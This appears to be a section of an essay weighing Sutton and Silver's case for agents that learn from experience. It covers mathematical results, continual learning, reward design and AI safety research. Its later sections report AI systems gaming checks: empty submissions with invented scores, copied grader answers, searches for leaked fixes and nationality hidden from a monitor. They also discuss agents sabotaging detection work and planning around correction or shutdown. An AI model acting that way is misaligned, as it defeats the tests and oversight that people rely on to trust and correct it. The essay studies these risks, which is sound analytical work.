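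In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

If Sutton meant that systems built on language models can't discover anything, these proofs refute him. One possible reply is that mathematics was always an exception. He had said so to Patel a year earlier, and he told Sequoia that mathematics resembles Go in that the agent already knows what each move does. This reply is consistent, but it limits his claim to the empirical world, where nobody can check a discovery by computation.

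The other reply is that models trained with rewards do have goals, so they aren't the pure imitators he was criticising. That is also reasonable, but it means his criticism no longer applies to the leading language models, since their developers all use reinforcement learning.

This evidence fits Silver and Sutton's essay better than it fits Sutton's speech. The essay predicted that new theorems would require more than imitation, and the systems that proved these theorems were trained with more than imitation. But it is hard to tell how much each kind of training contributed, because OpenAI has published the proofs but apparently not the training data, the rewards or the amount of computation it used for reinforcement learning.

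The little OpenAI has disclosed suggests that both pretraining and reinforcement learning contributed. The pretraining results that Pachocki published in November show a large improvement in next-token prediction for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, though that doesn't prove better pretraining was the cause. To separate the contributions, OpenAI could give the same model the same 88 hours before and after reinforcement learning. Even rare successes are valuable if a proof checker can pick them out. If each of 10,000 independent agents had a one in 10,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time.

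Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports the result and also mentions a dispute about whether the ideas were the model's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions and didn't get an answer.

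OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had access to the pair's private data, but in its first account it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models (Popular AI, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026). It has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). There is no public evidence that the pair's work influenced the model, but the uncertainty matters because a model that discovers a method through its own attempts is much stronger evidence for the era of experience than one that learned the method from its users' drafts.

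### Do models learn after release?

Sutton's other complaint is that language models stop learning when people start using them. "The weights never change," he told Sequoia's interviewers. They brought up Cursor's autocomplete model as an exception, and Javed thought a second Cursor model, Composer, was also learning from use. He counted both as continual learning, but objected that he couldn't teach such a model something for himself alone, because everyone else's data goes into the same update.

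The Codex dispute points to a slower way for models to learn from use. If a company trains its next model on data from its products, people's use of one version improves the next. The company decides what the model learns and when, so this is far from an agent that corrects itself as it works, but experience after release can eventually change the weights.

A model can also adapt without changing its weights, by using a correction from earlier in the conversation or reading notes it saved the week before. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that continual learning can be a property of a whole system, so the language model inside it doesn't have to keep learning. Silver and Sutton's essay allows for this in a footnote, which defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that adapts from experience "by any means" and gives adapting in context as an example.

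So Sutton's own essay counts some of what chatbots already do as learning from experience. The remaining question is how much they can learn this way. A fitness assistant could easily keep a note that its user hates early mornings, but it is less clear that notes could replace years of practice at something hard to put into words, such as reading an X-ray.

Patel accepts that this is a serious gap. He suggests that developers might let a model decide when to fine-tune itself on what it has seen, though he has heard that the simplest version of this works badly. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argued that the laboratories' spending suggested they did not expect to close the gap soon. They were paying an industry to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this work would soon be pointless if a system that learns on the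 job like a person were close.

Unfamiliar games offer a more direct test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an agent into small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. To score a level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent needs and squares the result, so an agent that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

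The foundation found that people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1% at launch. Because of the squaring, a model could score that low and still have finished some levels. But the scores do mean that the models learned far less from each action than people did, even though they had read vastly more than any person.

The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition used a small network that learned during play which actions changed the screen. It scored about 12.6%. This result fits Sutton's view that learning from one's own actions matters more here than knowledge of human text, although the preview had only a few games.

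The launch scores are for models from March 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Even a high score from a newer model would need careful interpretation, because its developers might have trained it on many similar games, so that it learned much of what it needed before the test. It might instead work out each new game within its context. That would be real learning from experience, but the model would lose what it learned when the game ended unless something saved it.

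## What would agents trained this way pursue, and could they be corrected?

Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to fit an agent's reward to its user's goal. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output the reward, and the user's feedback would gradually adjust the network.

### Two levels of learning

Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise whatever reward the network currently produces. At the upper level, the system changes the network so that the user is more satisfied with the results. They give no formula, but one way to write the idea is

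$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_w(x_t)\right], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\pi_w)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is what the sensors and the conversation record at time $t$, $w$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward network, and $F$ is the user's feedback on what the agent does.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to improve their fitness, and the weekly reward starts as the drop in the user's resting heart rate in beats per minute, plus the extra hours of sleep per night, plus the extra thousands of steps per day. Hard runs lower the heart rate by 3 and add 6,000 steps but take away an hour of sleep, so they earn $3 - 1 + 6 = 8$. Evening walks lower the heart rate by 2 and add half an hour of sleep and 3,000 steps, so they earn $2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5$. The lower level therefore settles on the runs.

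The user is exhausted and rates the running weeks 3 out of 10, compared with 8 for the walking weeks. The upper level then changes the weights, say to 1 for heart rate, 4 for sleep and 0.5 for steps. The runs now earn $3 - 4 + 3 = 2$ and the walks earn $2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5$, so the lower level switches to walks. A watch that takes a reading every minute supplies about 10,000 a week, while the user supplies one rating. Silver and Sutton hope a little human data can steer a lot of autonomous learning in this way.

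The reward includes the step count only because walking tends to make people fitter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. The upper level could learn to give steps less weight, but only after some weeks in which the user's step count did not track their fitness.

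### The essay's case for safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer opportunities to step in, so it has to be more trustworthy. Its reasoning may be harder to interpret once it moves away from human ways of thinking. They also mention lost jobs and misuse.

Silver and Sutton also see some safety benefits. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changed world, whereas an agent that keeps learning could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic. It could also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. The reward itself could be corrected by trial and error. In their example, a paperclip maximiser's reward would be modified in response to people's concern, before the system had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people set goals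 for each other and revise them when somebody games the system, and they concede that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

Finally, they argue that physical experiments take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Even a drug that AI designed would need trials on patients. This is true of medicine, but AI research consists largely of writing and running code. OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof because the work required no physical experiments. Silver's own plan to train agents in simulation would weaken this limit further.

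### A boat that never finished the race

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the score. They had assumed that a high score would require racing, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

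This is reward hacking, and here it was easy to spot and fix. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, suggests adding waypoints to the reward or removing the targets. He calls this the usual debugging loop: train the agent, see what it does, switch it off if it does the wrong thing, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He thinks this loop is how researchers such as Silver and Sutton have achieved so much without a general solution to reward hacking.

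Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but disagrees with nearly everything they say about its motives. If the fitness reward counts steps on a tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. In the example above, 50,000 extra steps a day would earn a reward of 25 even after the user's correction, compared with 5.5 for the walks. If the upper level then cut the weight on steps to zero, drugging the user to sleep three extra hours would earn 12. An agent powerful enough to coerce people could also force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam.

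A different problem, goal misgeneralisation, can arise even with a perfect reward. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans with its value function, which it learned from past rewards. If a plan is unlike anything the agent has tried, the value function's estimate can differ from the reward the plan would earn. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an alcohol problem even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but it would alarm a developer who was relying on the reward to control an agent. The reward can correct the value function after the agent has carried out a plan, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself somewhere out of reach.

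### When trial and error stops correcting the agent

Byrnes's main objection is that the debugging loop will eventually fail. An agent that plans well enough and expects its developers to shut it down or edit it will treat their intervention as an obstacle to plan around, just as it would plan around a cafeteria that might be closed at lunchtime.

Suppose an agent earns 6 units of reward a day for honest work and 10 for hacking. If it hacks in the first 30 days, its developers notice after a day and make it work honestly afterward. After 30 days, it will have enough access to stop them from correcting it. Over 100 days, hacking immediately earns $10 + 99 \times 6 = 604$, working honestly earns 600, and working honestly for 30 days before hacking earns $180 + 700 = 880$. An agent that looks only five days ahead would hack immediately, for 34 instead of 30, and its developers would catch it.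 Correction therefore stops short-sighted agents from hacking, but developers could easily mistake a patient hacker for a successfully trained agent.

The example assumes that the agent knows all this and that its access keeps growing. Today's developers can limit both. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue long-term goals, act in the world for years and predict how people will respond, which would make the example more realistic.

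Byrnes also doesn't think that the upper level solves the problem. He imagines a system that chooses among rewards by putting weights on 100 signals, such as body mass index, profits and "likes". If every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. He calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Making human feedback the overall reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote, leaves the agent with a reason to manipulate the person giving it.

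Silver addressed the paperclip scenario in a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being would notice that the growing number of paperclips was distressing people, and would switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. His reply works if people can still correct the agent and the harm causes visible distress before it becomes irreversible. It leaves open how to define well-being so that the agent can't raise the measured signal by changing the people.

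Sutton's public comments are more about the fear of AI than the design of the reward. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat was a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people were projecting onto them. Byrnes answers that the 2025 essay also tries to predict future AI from its algorithms. In September 2025, Sutton called fear of AI "exaggerated" and said that certain organisations and people benefit from it (Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025)). Two years earlier, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he had argued that granting advanced agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary, so part of the disagreement is about whether people should keep control at all.

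When Patel asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton replied that "the reward function is arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel, and he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. This fits a theory in which many different rewards could produce intelligence, but his answer offers little guidance on choosing a reward for an assistant. The added reward could also conflict with the user's goal, as when the novelty reward in one of Agent57's tests favoured avoiding the coin the agent was supposed to find.

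Byrnes also argues that the friendliness of today's chatbots is misleading evidence about these future agents. Pretraining turns what people wrote directly into what the model does, so the model inherits much of their ordinary decency. An agent that learns by reinforcement can watch somebody queue for ice cream and learn only that queuing leads to ice cream. Most people also have an innate drive to fit in and to care about others, but nobody knows how to write such a drive into a reward function. *Reward Function Design* explores rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent as well as on its behaviour, which Byrnes thinks is how human social drives work.

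If he is right, pretraining has a safety benefit that the debate about capabilities tends to leave out, and Ineffable would lose that benefit under its plan to do without pretraining. But his conclusion that such agents would almost certainly be callous is stronger than his argument supports. He identifies behaviour that would earn more reward than good behaviour, but this doesn't establish that training would produce an agent that looks for it.

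### Would the agent want its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that agents generally won't come to want reward for its own sake. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose to get the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a person who would rather have the pleasure of pizza than the pizza itself would be a reward optimizer.

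On his account, reward is a signal that changes the agent during training. Suppose people press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press it. If the robot cares about tidying and later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying.

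Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, so the fact that it selects for agents that get a lot of reward does not show that they will pursue reward. If the only reward is at a red exit, training favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek exits and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but few of them have that as their goal.

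We can test the idea in the corridor, where walking to the exit is worth 0.81. Suppose somebody adds a lever at A after the agent has learned this, and pulling it gives a reward of 2 and ends the walk. An agent that wanted reward and knew about the lever would pull it at once. The corridor agent's estimate for the lever is 0, so it walks on. If it tries the lever once while exploring, the estimate rises to 1, halfway to 2, and the agent prefers the lever from then on.

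Turner restricts his argument to methods like PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a world model. Silver and Sutton want agents that explore throughout their lives and plan with a model that predicts reward. Such an agent could predict the reward of 2 from the lever without ever having pulled it, and pull it for that reason. *Two notions of a goal* also notes that feedback keeps shaping a continual learner while it acts on its existing goals, whereas the two processes are separate when training ends before release. Turner's argument is therefore weakest for the kind of agent Silver and Sutton propose. It is also weaker for language models than for the robot, since a pretrained model has already been trained on text about reward, and further training could strengthen thoughts about it.

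The phrase "reward-maximising agent" can thus mean an agent whose behaviour brings in the most reward, or one that has reward as its goal. The 2021 hypothesis relies only on the first meaning, because it is about the abilities such behaviour requires. Predictions that an agent will seize control of its reward signal usually depend on the second. The CoastRunners boat could fit the first meaning without the second, because it needed no concept of a score to go round in circles. Training had strengthened the turns that hit targets. An agent like that can still do a lot of damage, so Turner's argument is not a reason to dismiss reward hacking.

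### What language models do when the check is weak

Byrnes points out in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that a released model that cheats on a user's task isn't strictly reward hacking, since nobody is giving it a reward. It may have learned to cheat from rewards in training, but an observer of the released model can't tell whether it did.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program early with an exit code that the test system counted as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Claude's training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

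The model learned to cheat, as the team had expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also reasoned about hiding harmful aims in half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, though nobody had trained it to do either.

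Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts then made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted as an agent. This is a problem for the upper level of Silver and Sutton's scheme, because a user who was happy with the conversation would have no reason to change the reward. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad. The researchers had supplied the tricks and picked vulnerable environments, so the study shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

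*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on realistic tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, the model had to prepare data, train a small classifier and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file in the classifier's place, along with invented scores. In another task, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answers in a folder and copied them.

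R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretraining but learned mainly from examples afterwards. The 95% intervals, 10.0–18.5% and 0.1–2.6%, are far apart. The two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. It clearly doesn't make cheating inevitable, because two Claude models with a broader mix of later training took no shortcuts at all on the standard tasks. Thaman then made the honest route harder and left the shortcuts as they were:

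| Model | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

No model took shortcuts less often on the harder versions. In chains of linked tasks, shortcuts also became much more common at the fifth step, the first the model couldn't check for itself. Better-protected tests, with stricter checks and less access to files, reduced the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while the success rate hardly changed. That supports the debugging loop, at least for shortcuts people already know about. When models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, usually as more efficient, so a monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%.

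Cheating can also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned first from examples and then by reinforcement in an environment where they could cheat. On a separate set of programming problems, the rate of reward hacking in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.38. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted several kinds of loophole in 21 text games, found that a model's behavior with one kind did little to predict its behavior with the others.

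More recent models still have this problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems they hadn't seen before, in an environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

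Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak answers. If so, it fits Turner's account quite well, since the models had learned a habit of searching that persisted even where it brought no reward. But a model can't know whether an answer has leaked until it looks, so the search could also be a calculated attempt to pass. Developers could weaken a habit by removing leaks from training, but a model that aimed to pass would go on to look for other weaknesses in the check.

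### Agents that don't plan ahead for reward

If the danger comes from long plans that people don't understand, developers could stop rewarding such plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method for this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to reward at any later time. MONA counts only the immediate reward for an action, $r^I$, plus an overseer's advance judgement of how useful the action will be, $r^A$:

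$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

The agent can still do useful things whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are useful. A hack's reward does not reinforce the earlier actions that set up the hack.

In the simplest of the three experiments, the agent's task is to push one box into a hole on a small grid. Each box that goes in earns 1, and each step loses 0.01. The round ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the intended route takes 5 steps, it earns 0.95. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole, taking 15 steps in total, it earns 1.85. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to do this. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera earns no approval and loses 0.01, so the agent doesn't learn it.

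In another experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The overseer judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but didn't use the reward for the code to train the test-writing step. The model got less measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that it never saw.

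The loan experiment is more worrying. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

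The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden code came back, because the first step now earned approval for influencing the copy. So MONA needs the kind of advance human judgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace with grounded rewards. Under MONA, the fitness assistant could learn to recommend walks after dinner only if the overseer had reason to expect them to work. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, is one of the people Silver and Sutton thank for comments on their essay.

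MONA agents could still outperform people, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. But the method doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user or writing code that just returns the expected test answers. The agent also still has a reason to mislead its overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, where developers can mostly detect and fix hacks. Byrnes considers it too limiting for the most capable AI, because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that such systems will probably need long-term goals.

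MONA may reduce performance more when the overseer is imperfect. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid and replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the original results for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect overseer led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a learned overseer never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might close much of the gap, or it might lead to hacking.
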